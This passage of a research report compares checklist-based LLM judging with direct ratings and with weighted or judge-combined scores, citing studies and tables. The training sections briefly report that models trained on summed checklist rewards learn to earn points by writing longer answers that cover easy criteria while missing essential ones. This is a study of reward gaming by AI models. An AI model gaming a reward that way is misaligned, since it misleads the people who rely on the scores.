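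Agreement is easier when there are only two possible answers. To see how much this mattered, Lee and colleagues converted G-Eval's grades into "high" and "low". Kappa on SummEval rose from 0.19 to 0.28, about a third of the way to CheckEval's 0.48, so most of CheckEval's advantage has some other cause.

Agreement between judges is useful to anyone who has to replace one judge with another, but judges can agree perfectly on a useless score. If a checklist had two questions, one that every summary passes and one that every summary fails, all judges would give the same answers and alpha over those answers would be 1, yet every summary would score 0.5. Real checklists are less extreme, but any mixture of easy and hard questions can raise agreement on the answers without making it clearer which text is better.

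In CheckEval's results, agreement among judges and agreement with people do not always improve together. On Topical-Chat, kappa among the three smallest judges rose only from 0.16 to 0.17, although one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, went from a correlation of 0.11 with people to 0.46. Among the three largest judges, kappa rose from 0.51 to 0.67, while Qwen2.5-72B's agreement with the human ratings fell.

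### A new checklist for each prompt

CheckEval uses the same questions for every summary, while RocketEval (Wei et al., ICLR 2025) uses a different checklist for each prompt. GPT-4o reads the prompt and writes five to ten questions, and a much smaller model answers them for each response. The questions can contain knowledge that the small model lacks. In one example, the user asks for the date of the 15th day after Christmas in 2024, and one of the checklist questions is whether the response includes "Jan 9 2025".

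The small judge answers each question in a separate query. Wei and colleagues had found that earlier answers influence later ones. Switching all the earlier answers from "yes" to "no" often changed a judge's verdict on the next question. The effect grew with the number of earlier questions and tended to be stronger in smaller models. The final score averages the small judge's probabilities of "yes" with equal weights.

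They tested this on human judgements from MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn prompts. People had compared the responses of six models and chosen a winner or a tie. The judge scored each response on its own, and a difference of less than 0.1 between two scores counted as a tie. Guessing at random among the three outcomes would match people 33.3% of the time, and two people matched each other 64.7% of the time. The table shows how often seven of the thirteen small judges matched people:

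| Judge | Rating after reasoning | Rating without reasoning | Six fixed questions | Checklist for each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 55.6% | 51.4% | 46.9% | 63.8% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 57.8% | 53.0% | 53.1% | 63.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 54.7% | 47.6% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
| Phi-3-mini | 52.8% | 33.8% | 42.1% | 61.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 37.9% | 39.2% | 43.9% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 31.1% | 25.1% | 46.5% | 60.7% |
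| Llama-3.2-1B | 32.6% | 22.5% | 36.5% | 33.6% |

All thirteen judges agreed with people better with the tailored checklist than with either kind of rating. Llama-3-8B gained 8.2 percentage points over its reasoned rating, which brought it within one point of the agreement between humans. Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from slightly below chance to 60.7%. Llama-3.2-1B hardly improved, so a judge can evidently be too weak to answer even simple questions about a response.

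The six fixed questions were about helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail. Llama-3-8B judged considerably worse with them than with a reasoned rating, and they helped only some of the smallest judges. Turning a grade into yes/no questions therefore isn't enough to improve judging reliably. Whether a response has "depth" is about as vague as whether it deserves a 7, and the judge can answer only yes or no.

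Much of the gain probably comes from GPT-4o, which matched people 66.6% of the time by itself. Other kinds of help from it are also effective. On WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, Wei and colleagues replaced Qwen2-1.5B's own analysis of each response with one written by GPT-4o. Qwen2-1.5B's agreement with a different strong judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rose from 36.4% to 58.2% without it answering any checklist questions. The comparison with human judgements doesn't include a direct rating with help of this kind, so it can't separate the benefit of a checklist from the benefit of a stronger model's knowledge.

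Ties may also explain some of the gain. When they gave ratings, several of the smallest judges matched people less than a third of the time, which is worse than random guessing. This could happen if they rated both responses in most pairs the same when people usually preferred one. Averaging probabilities avoids most ties, so it could raise agreement even if the judge is no better at evaluating responses.

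The method is still useful to somebody who can't afford a large judge. Wei and colleagues estimate that evaluating 1,000 models on WildBench would cost $3,400 with GPT-4o but only $71 with Llama-3-8B, including the cost of the checklists. However, they didn't try the checklist with 70-billion-parameter judges, and Llama-3-70B matched people 64.8% of the time with a plain rating and no reasoning, slightly better than any of the small judges with an equally weighted checklist.

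The choice of method matters less for ranking whole models than for single comparisons. With Llama-3-8B as the judge, the rankings of 12 models on WildBench had Spearman correlations with the human votes in Chatbot Arena of 0.923 for reasoned ratings, 0.972 for the six fixed questions and 0.979 for the tailored checklists. The fixed questions were nearly as good as the tailored checklists, although they did badly on single comparisons. With Qwen2-7B as the judge, the tailored checklists gave a slightly worse ranking than reasoned ratings (0.895 compared with 0.909).

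### When the judge writes its own checklist

Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, tested checklists without help from a stronger writer. The same model, GLM-4.7-Flash, wrote the criteria and judged the responses. In the simplest version, it wrote the whole checklist in one go from the prompt. They compared this with a direct judgement and with their own method, ARTS-Hybrid, on six sets of response pairs:

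| Benchmark | Direct | One-shot checklist | ARTS-Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 63.1% | 58.6% | 64.3% |
| RM-Bench, chat | 61.2% | 60.5% | 64.3% |
| RewardBench, chat | 87.2% | 82.4% | 89.4% |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 58.1% | 64.5% | 68.2% |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 52.9% | 56.3% | 55.6% |
| RewardBench 2, focus | 79.8% | 80.3% | 85.6% |

The one-shot checklist did worse than the direct judgement on three benchmarks and better on the other three, and both methods average 67.1% over the six. Some of the differences are tiny. The RM-Bench percentages are consistent with a set of 129 pairs, which would mean the two methods differ by one pair.

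ARTS-Hybrid was better than the direct judgement on all six, by 1 to 10 points. It starts with broad qualities and splits them into narrower criteria. It then tests these on six sample responses and gives priority to criteria that separate the responses and that two judges apply the same way. Its criteria carry importance weights from 1 to 5, so this result isn't evidence for an unweighted score. Qian and colleagues don't say whether the one-shot criteria also had weights.

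One example shows two ways a one-shot checklist can go wrong. A student asks what an article's purpose is, which words or phrases indicate it, and how the text connects to Chapter One and the Prologue of *Hidden Figures*. The checklist requires complete sentences, which the student did not ask for. It also puts both connections into one criterion, so a response that explains only one gets no more credit than one that explains neither. ARTS-Hybrid gives each connection its own criterion.

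The effect of a checklist also depends on the judge. In a further test with two larger judges, the one-shot checklist raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-397B from 77.1% to 80.6% but lowered that of Llama 3.1 405B from 57.4% to 41.5%. Llama's score with the checklist is below the 50% expected from random guessing, so I suspect that ties or unusable answers counted as errors.

### What should the judge list?

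A judge can also make its own list while it reads. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) tested whether this helps a judge decide if a reference text supports an answer fully, partially or not at all. Zhang kept the inputs the same and the instructions similarly detailed, but varied whether the judge had to break the answer, the reference, both or neither into separate claims. When it didn't have to break down either, the judge followed a short rubric that mentioned correctness and completeness.

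The judge always assigned the final label directly, with no formula to add up the claims, so this isn't quite a test of checklist scores. Zhang also constructed the correct labels instead of collecting them from human raters. An exact copy of the reference counted as fully supported, and an answer with about half of its content counted as partially supported.

The most informative results are on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that have several correct answers. GPT-4.1 chose the right label 56.5% of the time when it listed the claims in the answer, 72.0% when it made no list and 93.3% when it listed the claims in the reference. Listing the answer's claims did worst because every claim in an incomplete answer can be correct, and the list doesn't include what is missing. GPT-4.1 recognised only 16% of the incomplete answers when it listed their claims, compared with 87% when it listed the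 reference's. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini Flash Lite showed the same order.

Listing the answer's claims worked slightly better than making no list on TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers are common misconceptions that contradict the reference. These false claims appear in the answer itself, so the judge can find them.

Most of the checklists discussed so far come from the request, so they work more like the list of reference claims. They name what a response should contain, which lets the judge notice omissions. Whether this improves agreement with people depends on whether they mind the omissions. Zhang labelled 60 of the answers by hand and accepted nine of the incomplete ASQA answers as fully supported. One gave the date the states ratified the 13th Amendment but left out when Congress had passed it. With these labels the order was reversed. GPT-4.1 got 54 of 60 right when it listed the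 answer's claims, 53 with no list, and 51 when it listed the reference's claims. The differences are only one to three answers, and one person did all the labelling. Still, a checklist that penalises omissions that people accept could agree with them less.

### The same judge as a trainer

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* compares the two kinds of scoring by their effect on training. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored pairs of responses, and the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to prefer the higher-scoring response in each pair. In one version the judge used the checklist scoring described earlier. In the other it gave one overall mark from 0 to 100, with a nearly identical prompt and the same averaging over 25 marks. These are the trained models' benchmark results:

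| Benchmark | Before training | Trained on overall marks | Trained on checklist scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 77.3 | 75.2 | 78.6 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 76.1 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench (all constraints met) | 71.4 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 51.0 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 28.8 | 36.2 |

Training on checklist scores improved the model on all five benchmarks, while training on overall marks made it slightly worse on four and clearly worse on the fifth, AlpacaEval. This may be because the judge's overall marks did not always separate good responses from bad ones. In one training example, a request to translate a greeting into Spanish, the judge gave an overall mark of 100 both to a correct translation and to a garbled string of words and symbols from several languages. When it used the checklist, it gave the correct translation 95.2 and the garbled string 0.

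This is good evidence that a checklist can make the same judge more useful, but it doesn't show that unweighted scores agree better with people, because the checklist items carried importance weights and programs helped to check some of them. InFoBench is a checklist benchmark, so checklist training should do well there. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval instead compare a model's responses with GPT-4's, and the checklist still led by 3.6 points on Arena-Hard and 7.4 on AlpacaEval. Adjusting for response length reduces the AlpacaEval gap to 3.7 points.

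The study compares checklist scores with recorded preferences on RewardBench but gives no figure for the overall marks. On the hard chat questions, the checklist scores had an accuracy of 80.7%, compared with 89.9% for Skywork, a model trained to predict preferences. Although Skywork's scores matched those preferences more often, training on them gave worse results on IFEval and FollowBench than training on checklist scores.

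### Was the direct rating a fair rival?

A checklist looks better when it is compared with a poor direct rating, and the choice of grading scale may weaken a direct rating. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the scale matters. Twelve graduate students and six language models graded the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The intraclass correlation between the average human grade and the average model grade was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. Unlike Pearson's correlation, the intraclass correlation also falls when one side consistently gives higher grades.

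The choice of scale therefore makes some difference, but it probably doesn't explain the results above. Lee and colleagues used a scale of 1 to 5 on SummEval, close to the scale that did best both overall and on the SummEval items. Wei and colleagues used 1 to 10, close to the scale that did worst overall but best on the MT-Bench items (0.570, compared with 0.517 for 0–5). These differences are rough because there were only 25 items from each benchmark.

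The choice of judge mattered much more. When the six judges gave direct ratings on the 0–5 scale, agreement with people ranged from 0.596 for Mistral-7B to 0.816 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o was one of the worst at direct rating in the CheckEval study. The tasks and measures differ, but this is another reason to suspect that G-Eval's format, rather than GPT-4o's judgement, caused the 0.32.

Reasoning before the rating can also affect how well a direct rating agrees with people. On MT-Bench, it helped Llama-3-8B but lowered Llama-3-70B's agreement from 64.8% to 60.4%. A fair test would therefore compare the checklist with whichever direct rating works better for each judge. In the CheckEval study, the checklist's median gain over the better of two direct ratings on SummEval is only about 0.03, although picking the better rating after seeing the results gives direct rating a slight advantage. In the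 RocketEval study, the tailored checklist beats the better of the two ratings for every small judge, usually by several points.

More computation doesn't seem to improve the direct rating, at least where it already agrees well with people. When Lee and colleagues had Mistral-Large rate the Topical-Chat replies three times and averaged the grades, the Spearman correlation with human ratings stayed at 0.64.

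### When a checklist is worth using

The case for a checklist is strongest when the judge is weak and good questions can come from another source. In RocketEval, a small judge using GPT-4o's questions agreed with people almost as well as a much larger judge did. CheckEval found only small gains for judges that already give good ratings, and all of its judges are now at least two years old. Newer results from Qian and colleagues are mixed, so I wouldn't assume that a current frontier model needs a checklist to agree with people.

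The questions should also be specific to the prompt. Six general questions did worse than a reasoned rating for most of the judges with more than three billion parameters. CheckEval's general checklists worked, but each had 20 to 35 detailed questions on a single quality, and all the texts in a dataset were of the same kind.

Checklists work best when the requirements are explicit. For example, Dana's email to the landlord left out the deadline for the repair. A judge giving an overall grade may miss this, but a judge that has to answer a question about the deadline will probably notice. Consistent with this, the one-shot checklist of Qian and colleagues did better than direct judgement by 3.3 points on precise instructions, but worse by 4.8 on ordinary chat, where people may prefer a response for reasons the checklist doesn't cover.

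Readers can test this on their own data with fairly little work, by scoring the same human-labelled pairs both ways and looking only at the pairs where one method is right and the other is wrong. If there are 30 of these and the checklist is right on 20, that is weak evidence that the checklist is better, because two equally good methods would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten.

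## Is it better to let the judge combine the answers itself?

An evaluator can show the judge the checklist and ask it for one overall grade, or for the better of two responses, instead of adding up its verdicts with a formula. This report calls the result a *judge-combined score*. Some papers call this method implicit aggregation, and call the use of a formula explicit aggregation. The judge's overall grade seems to be the safer reward for training a model. When the goal is to rank models, the results depend less on the choice of judge if a formula combines the verdicts. Few studies have compared both methods with human ratings, so it is less clear which agrees better with people.

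### Weights that nobody chose

Dana's email to the landlord met four of five criteria, so the unweighted formula always gives it 0.8. A judge given the same five questions might score the email 8 out of 10 for the same reason, or 5 because it left out the deadline, which was the point of the message. Either way, the judge has weighted the criteria somehow, but its output doesn't show the weights, and they may be different for the next email.

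The main argument for letting the judge combine the answers is flexibility. A weighted sum gives an email the same credit for a polite tone whatever else it contains. A judge can give politeness little weight when the email makes the wrong request, and can account for faults that no criterion mentions. But the judge can also largely ignore the checklist, and readers can't tell from the grade alone whether it has.

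An evaluator can estimate the hidden weights by experiment. If adding the deadline to Dana's email raises the grade from 5 to 9, the deadline is worth four points in that email. But this takes a pair of texts for every criterion, and the estimate may change if another criterion fails, whereas anyone can read the weights directly from a formula.

The method has two versions. In the first, the judge only reads the checklist. Gunjal and colleagues tell it to consider the criteria "holistically" and return a whole number from 1 to 10. In the second, the judge answers every question before giving its overall verdict. This lets researchers check the individual answers and calculate the share of criteria met from the same output. The judge can still give an overall verdict that doesn't follow from its answers.

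### Repeatability and cost

Malaquias Junior and colleagues compared how three judges ranked 16 models. When each judge decided the overall scores itself, using a checklist for guidance, the two least similar rankings matched on only 7 models. When the judges instead answered yes or no to each criterion and a formula calculated the share met, the two least similar rankings matched on 14. They matched on all 16 after the researchers filtered out about a third of the criteria.

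The perfect agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the filter relied on the same three judges' verdicts on the same 16 models. Among other things, it removed criteria that the two best models failed and the worst one passed, which made the rankings more stable almost by design. The 14 matching ranks don't have this problem, but they come from about 12,900 verdicts per model, compared with 1,000 overall grades, so random errors had more chance to cancel out. Both results measure how well the judges agree with each other, not with people.

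A judge-combined score is cheap because it takes one query per response and the judge can reply with a single number. A formula can also be cheap if the judge gives all its verdicts in one query. With one query per criterion, the checklists of Malaquias Junior and colleagues would need nearly 13 queries per response. They put the whole checklist into one query instead, and testing a new model costs about $2.10 with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge.

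Asking everything at once, however, can cause a *halo effect*, in which a good impression on one point raises the marks on others. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate queries in its main runs to avoid this. Separate queries can protect a score calculated by formula, but not an overall grade, because the judge has to consider everything together to give one.

Making the judge write more before its verdict doesn't always help. Zhang's judges did worse on ASQA when they first listed the claims in the answer, and they used 65 to 81 more tokens (word pieces) per query. On QAMPARI, where the lists were long, listing the claims lowered accuracy by 1.75 to 7 percentage points and took 176 to 293 more tokens. These judges listed claims rather than answering a checklist, but the result is a reason to test whether the extra writing improves verdicts enough to justify the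 extra tokens.

### Eight judges and six kinds of checklist

*Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed test of judge-combined scores against human judgements. The judge answered each question with "yes", "no" or "not applicable", and then chose the better response or gave a grade from 1 to 5. The researchers never calculated the share of criteria met, so their results don't show how well an unweighted score works, though they are sometimes relevant to checklists in general.

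The human judgements came from two sets. LLMBar has 885 pairs of responses, each with a label for the better one, and some of the pairs are designed to mislead a language model. The other set is the 250 InFoBench responses that three experts had graded from 1 to 5. The judges were GPT-4o and seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

GPT-4o wrote the checklists in six ways. The baseline prompt asked for precise yes/no questions about the essential requirements. A second prompt also told GPT-4o to consider what a good answer might contain, which led to questions such as whether a derivative simplifies to 4x + 5. Of the next two versions, one had half as many questions as the baseline and the other had one and a half times as many. In the fifth, GPT-4o criticised and rewrote its baseline checklist, and the sixth used a prompt from an earlier study. On LLMBar, the average length ranged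 from 2.3 to 7.0 questions.

Furuhashi and colleagues also asked whether a judge should use the checklist only when it is unsure. The judge first evaluated each item ten times without a checklist. If enough of the ten results disagreed, it used the checklist. Otherwise, it kept the first result. For example, a vote of seven to three would trigger the checklist at a threshold of three dissenting votes, but not at four. For grades, the trigger was the standard deviation across the ten evaluations.

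Eight judges and six kinds of checklist make 48 combinations. On LLMBar, selective use made a statistically significant difference in 20 of them:

| Judge | Checklist types with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6 of 6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3 of 6 |
| Gemma-2-27B, Mistral-Small-24B, Ministral-8B, Llama-3.1-8B | 0 of 6 each |

Chance alone would produce two or three significant results out of 48, so the effect is probably real for some judges. Size doesn't predict which ones, since the method helped both GPT-4o and two of the smallest models. The gain for a user is harder to estimate. Furuhashi and colleagues tried five thresholds and don't specify which one they used when they describe the significance test, whereas a user would have to choose one in advance.

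On InFoBench, none of the 48 combinations showed a significant difference. This could mean that checklists help with comparisons but not with grades. However, a small improvement would be hard to detect on InFoBench even if it existed, because the dataset has fewer than a third as many items as LLMBar and its human grades are much noisier. The correlation between InFoBench's experts was 0.353 on the easy instructions and 0.519 on the hard ones, whereas LLMBar's annotators agreed more than 90% of the time.

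The results for using a checklist every time follow the same pattern. On LLMBar, using no checklist was the worst of the seven options for six of the eight judges, which would be very unlikely if checklists made no difference, but the gains for small judges were slight. On InFoBench, using no checklist was neither the best nor the worst option for any judge, and a poorly chosen checklist was worse than none. No way of writing the checklist was consistently best on either dataset.

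### Good questions that made the grades worse

Furuhashi and colleagues removed questions one at a time to find out which were responsible. They used Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, on checklists that had moved its score much closer to or further from the human score. Suppose people gave a response 4, and the judge gave it 2.5 with the full checklist and 3.0 without one of the questions. Removing that question reduces the error from 1.5 to 1.0, so the question counts as "negative". A question counts as "positive" if removing it increases the error.

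In the checklists that had made agreement worse, 42.0% of the questions on LLMBar (3,847 of 9,157) and 40.7% on InFoBench (599 of 1,472) were negative. Most of the effects were tiny, though. On LLMBar, they were mostly between −0.1 and 0.1, and one changed vote in ten would produce an effect of 0.1. A judge's votes vary from run to run, so removing a question that does nothing will sometimes seem to help.

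Surprisingly, most of the questions with large negative effects looked reasonable. Furuhashi and colleagues read 204 of them and considered 177 reasonable for the task. On InFoBench, they also compared the questions with the checklists that people had written for the same instructions. Of the 102 most harmful questions, 75 had a human-written counterpart, compared with 29 of the 56 helpful ones. So a question's resemblance to one an expert would ask did not indicate that it would bring the judge closer to the experts' grades.

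Furuhashi and colleagues take this as a sign that the human grades are inconsistent, and the weak agreement between the experts supports this interpretation. But a reasonable question can also make the grade less accurate if the judge answers it wrongly or gives it too much weight. In one example, the task was to identify the programming language of a line of code. People gave the response the top grade of 5, and so did Qwen2.5-7B without a checklist, but it gave a lower grade with one. The checklist's two questions asked whether the response recognised the `printf` function and the form of the conditional statement as typical of C, so a correct response that only said "C" would fail both.

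The same question can also help in one checklist and hurt in another. For a task about making an email more professional, asking whether the subject line was appropriate helped in the baseline checklist but hurt in the one from the earlier study's prompt. With a formula, one could check the verdict and the weight separately to find the cause, but here the judge combines them without showing how.

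Because Furuhashi and colleagues always let the judge decide, their study can't show whether a formula would have agreed with people better. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) comes closer to that comparison. On essays and instruction following, the judge either made one overall judgement with a holistic rubric or scored separate criteria, which a rule then combined. The combined scores didn't consistently agree with human raters better than the overall judgements did.

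The study attributes this partly to the complexity of some rubrics and partly to the way it combined the scores. Under one of its rules, Pareto dominance, an essay is better only if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. An essay that wins on four criteria and narrowly loses on the fifth isn't counted as better, so a single mistaken verdict can change the result. A sum is much less sensitive to one mistake, so the finding is weaker evidence against sums than against strict rules.

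### Which makes a better training reward?

Most direct comparisons of the two methods come from training, which repeatedly adjusts a model to produce higher-scoring responses. This is a demanding test of a scoring method, because the model will learn ways to earn points without giving better answers.

Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions with two kinds of reward. GPT-4o-mini either judged each checklist item separately, for a weighted sum, or gave one overall grade from 1 to 10. The overall grade produced the best results, even though HealthBench, the medical test, uses a weighted sum itself, which should favour a model trained on one. Gunjal and colleagues conclude that fixed weights offer more control but "can be brittle". They used only one set of weights, so a better-chosen set might have done as well.

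They also tested judges directly, with and without a checklist but not with a formula. They took 3,027 medical answers that clinicians had approved and had a language model write a worse version of each, for example by removing a safety warning. Judges of every size graded the approved answer higher more often when they had the checklist, and the smallest judges gained most. These pairs are probably easier to judge than pairs of ordinary responses, since the worse answer has a deliberate fault. People checked that the altered answers were worse, but the test doesn't measure finer preferences.

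Giving the judge the checklist also helped in training, but much more with the smaller of two judges. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the trained model scored 26.7% on the medical test when the judge had the checklist and 22.0% when it didn't. With a 14-billion-parameter judge from the same family, the scores were 25.0% and 24.9%.

Developers of a 31-billion-parameter medical model repeated the comparison between a sum and an overall grade in 2026, and got a different result at first sight. After 200 training steps, the weighted sum had produced the higher scores on two sets of HealthBench conversations. But the order reversed once they adjusted the scores for the length of the answers:

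| Training reward | Hard: raw | Hard: adjusted | Professional: raw | Professional: adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 56.19 | 3.82 | 68.30 | 44.57 |
| Judge's overall grade | 50.50 | 31.94 | 64.07 | 53.45 |

The length adjustment leaves the score of a 2,000-character answer unchanged. On the Hard set, it subtracts 7.84 points for every additional 1,000 characters, so the scores imply that answers averaged about 8,700 characters from the model trained on the weighted sum and 4,400 from the model trained on the overall grade. The model trained on the sum wrote about twice as much for a gain of 5.7 points.

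How much this matters depends on the penalty for long answers. Applying the Professional set's milder penalty of 2.94 points per 1,000 characters to the Hard set would give about 37 for the sum and 44 for the overall grade, a gap of 7 points instead of 28. The sum would come out ahead only if the penalty were less than about 1.3 points per 1,000 characters.

The developers suggest that the summed score and the judge's overall grade treat the last few criteria differently. Suppose a response already meets 16 of 20 equally weighted criteria. Adding a paragraph that covers one more raises the summed score from 0.80 to 0.85, the same gain as for the first criterion. A judge that would already give the response 9 out of 10 may not change its grade, in which case the model has no reason to add the paragraph. Consistent with this explanation, the model trained on the summed score met 89.6% of the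 positive criteria in training, compared with 72.9% for the model trained on the overall grade, though the developers didn't test the explanation separately. They still chose the overall grade for their model.

### Is it only about length?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested the effect of the combination rule more strictly. It kept the wording of every criterion the same and changed only how the reward combined them. Another language model then judged the trained models' medical answers in two ways. "Coverage" is the ordinary HealthBench score. "Appropriateness" uses separate criteria on which physicians had agreed, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly, and which played no part in training. These are the averages over three training runs of a 4-billion-parameter model:

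| Model | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on a weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained on the judge's overall grade | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Trained on a weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |

The overall grade did better on both measures. It recovered nearly 40% of the appropriateness lost with the sum, but the model remained well below its starting level. Halving the length limit made the answers 42% shorter but barely improved their appropriateness, so length can't be the whole problem. The study's explanation is compensation, where meeting easy criteria makes up for missing an essential one.

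The overall grade also did better than the sum in dialogue, but in science it recovered little of the loss. The study suggests that science criteria require real derivations, and that a judge has difficulty assessing a whole list of them at once.

These experiments don't show that an overall grade is better for marking finished responses. A model that has never trained on a checklist has had no chance to learn to exploit it, so a sum may rank its responses well. Choosing the best of many drafts carries more risk than marking finished responses, though less than training, because a long draft that touches on everything is more likely to win when there are many to choose from.

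### Combining a grade and a formula

An evaluation can also use both methods. *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (He, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) proposes DualJudge, which mixes a direct rating with a weighted score over explicit criteria. The judge sets the weights by comparing the criteria in pairs, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9.

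These comparisons can contradict each other. If accuracy is three times as important as clarity, and clarity twice as important as style, then accuracy should be six times as important as style. A *consistency ratio* measures how far the judge's answers depart from this, with 0 meaning no contradiction. DualJudge relies less on the structured score when the ratio is higher:

final score = *α* × structured score + (1 − *α*) × direct rating, where *α* = e^(−7 × consistency ratio)

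At a ratio of 0, the combined score equals the structured score. At 0.05, *α* is 0.70, so a structured score of 0.8 and a direct rating of 0.6 combine to 0.74. At 0.15, the highest ratio that He and colleagues accept, *α* is 0.35, so the direct rating gets most of the weight.

They tested this on 620 pairs from JudgeBench, with four judges and two scales for the scores. The table gives the accuracy of the version that treats the judge's comparisons as exact numbers:

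| Judge | Direct, 1–10 | DualJudge, 1–10 | Direct, 1–5 | DualJudge, 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 69.8% | 77.0% | 71.8% | 78.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75.8% | 82.1% | 75.0% | 78.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 82.7% | 84.1% | 81.9% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 87.4% | 87.2% | 85.7% | 87.0% |

The weakest judge gained six to seven points, while the strongest gained about one point on the 1–5 scale and nothing on the 1–10 scale. A second version, which represents each comparison as a range to allow for the judge's uncertainty, reached 77.6% with the weakest judge on the 1–10 scale.

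Some of the gain may come from breaking ties. Whole-number ratings often give both responses the same grade, and in one of He and colleagues' examples the structured score separates two responses that tied on direct ratings. The labels in JudgeBench record which response is correct, not which one people prefer. DualJudge may therefore help a weak judge recognise correct answers, but whether the mixture also agrees better with human preferences is untested.

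## How much can weights change the result?

Weights usually change the ranking of a large set of responses only a little, because weighted and unweighted scores add up the same verdicts. Weights matter more when two responses are close, as good drafts of the same text often are. A criterion's assigned weight can also differ a lot from its influence on the ranking.

### When weights can reverse an order

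A criterion that two responses both meet, or both fail, adds the same amount to their scores. Only the criteria on which they differ can separate them, so response A scores higher than response B exactly when:

total weight of the criteria only A meets > total weight of the criteria only B meets

In the rice example, A's correct answer has a weight of 5, which is more than the combined weight of the three minor criteria that only B meets. With equal weights, those three criteria would count for more than the correct answer, which is why Yang and colleagues object to equal weights.

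If response A meets every criterion that B meets and at least one more, A wins with any positive weights. Such pairs become rarer as the number of criteria on which the responses differ grows. If each difference is independently equally likely to favour either response, one response wins on all of them half the time when there are two differences, but only one time in 16 when there are five. In practice it probably happens more often, since a better response tends to be better in several ways.

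The range of the weights also limits how much they can change the result. Suppose A meets four criteria that B misses, and B meets one that A misses. B can overtake A only if the heaviest weight is more than four times the lightest. Annotators for *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning, give desirable features a weight from 1 for a "nice-to-have" detail to 3 for something critically important. Weights in that range can't reverse a lead of four to one, but they can reverse a lead of two to one. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which tests how well AI agents build financial spreadsheets, has weights from 0.08% of the total for the right file extension to 10.36% for an accurate final calculation. The heaviest is about 130 times the lightest, so the weights could reverse most leads. With equal weights, each of the 129 criteria would count for 0.78%.

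### How similar are the two sets of scores?

Suppose the verdicts on a checklist's *K* criteria all have variance *s*², and every pair of verdicts has correlation *r*. Let *m* be the average weight, and let *V* be the standard deviation of the weights divided by *m*, so *V* is 0 when all the weights are equal.

Each verdict has a covariance of *s*² with itself and *rs*² with each of the other *K* − 1 verdicts. Its covariance with the unweighted sum is therefore *s*²*c*, where *c* = 1 + (*K* − 1)*r*. Adding up over all the criteria gives:

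- variance of the unweighted sum = *K* *s*² *c*
- covariance of the two sums = *K* *m* *s*² *c*
- variance of the weighted sum = *K* *m*² *s*² (*c* + (1 − *r*)*V*²)

Dividing the covariance by the square root of the product of the variances gives the correlation between weighted and unweighted scores:

correlation = 1 / √(1 + (1 − *r*)*V*² / (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*))

If half of ten criteria have a weight of 0.5 and the other half 1.5, *V* is 0.5. The correlation between weighted and unweighted scores is then 0.894 if the verdicts are unrelated (*r* = 0) and 0.977 if *r* is 0.3. Weights of 1 and 3 give the same result because only the ratio matters. This ratio is realistic, since *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a dataset called PointRubric whose official weights are 3 for "hard" criteria and 1 for "soft" ones.

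The table shows some other sets of ten weights:

| Weights | *V* | Correlation if *r* = 0 | Correlation if *r* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 in roughly equal numbers | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Half 1, half 3 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| The rice weights (5, 2, 1, 1, 1), each used twice | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Half 0, half 1 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| All the weight on one criterion | 3.00 | 0.32 | 0.61 |

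When verdicts are positively correlated, the criteria partly measure the same thing, so their weights matter less. This effect is stronger in longer checklists. With 30 criteria, weights of 1 and 3 and an *r* of 0.3, the correlation between weighted and unweighted scores rises to 0.991. If *r* is 0, the length makes no difference.

### Close pairs can still flip

Two scores with a correlation of 0.977 can still put many pairs in opposite orders. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the share of pairs they order differently is the angle whose cosine is the correlation, divided by 180°. This is about 7% of pairs at a correlation of 0.977 and 15% at 0.894.

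Most of these pairs have close scores to begin with. Suppose A meets two criteria weighted 0.5 each that B fails, and B meets one criterion weighted 1.5 that A fails. On a ten-item checklist, A leads by 0.10 without weights and B leads by 0.05 with them. Weights will rarely reverse the order of a strong response and a very weak one, but eight drafts by the same model may well include several pairs this close.

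The share of pairs that flip also limits how much weights can improve pairwise accuracy. If 7% of pairs flip and the new order is right in 60% of those, accuracy rises by only 1.4 percentage points (0.07 × 0.60 − 0.07 × 0.40). If the new order were right in all of them, accuracy would rise by 7 points. A gain of two or three points can therefore mean that the new order is right for most of the flipped pairs.

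### The classical case for equal weights

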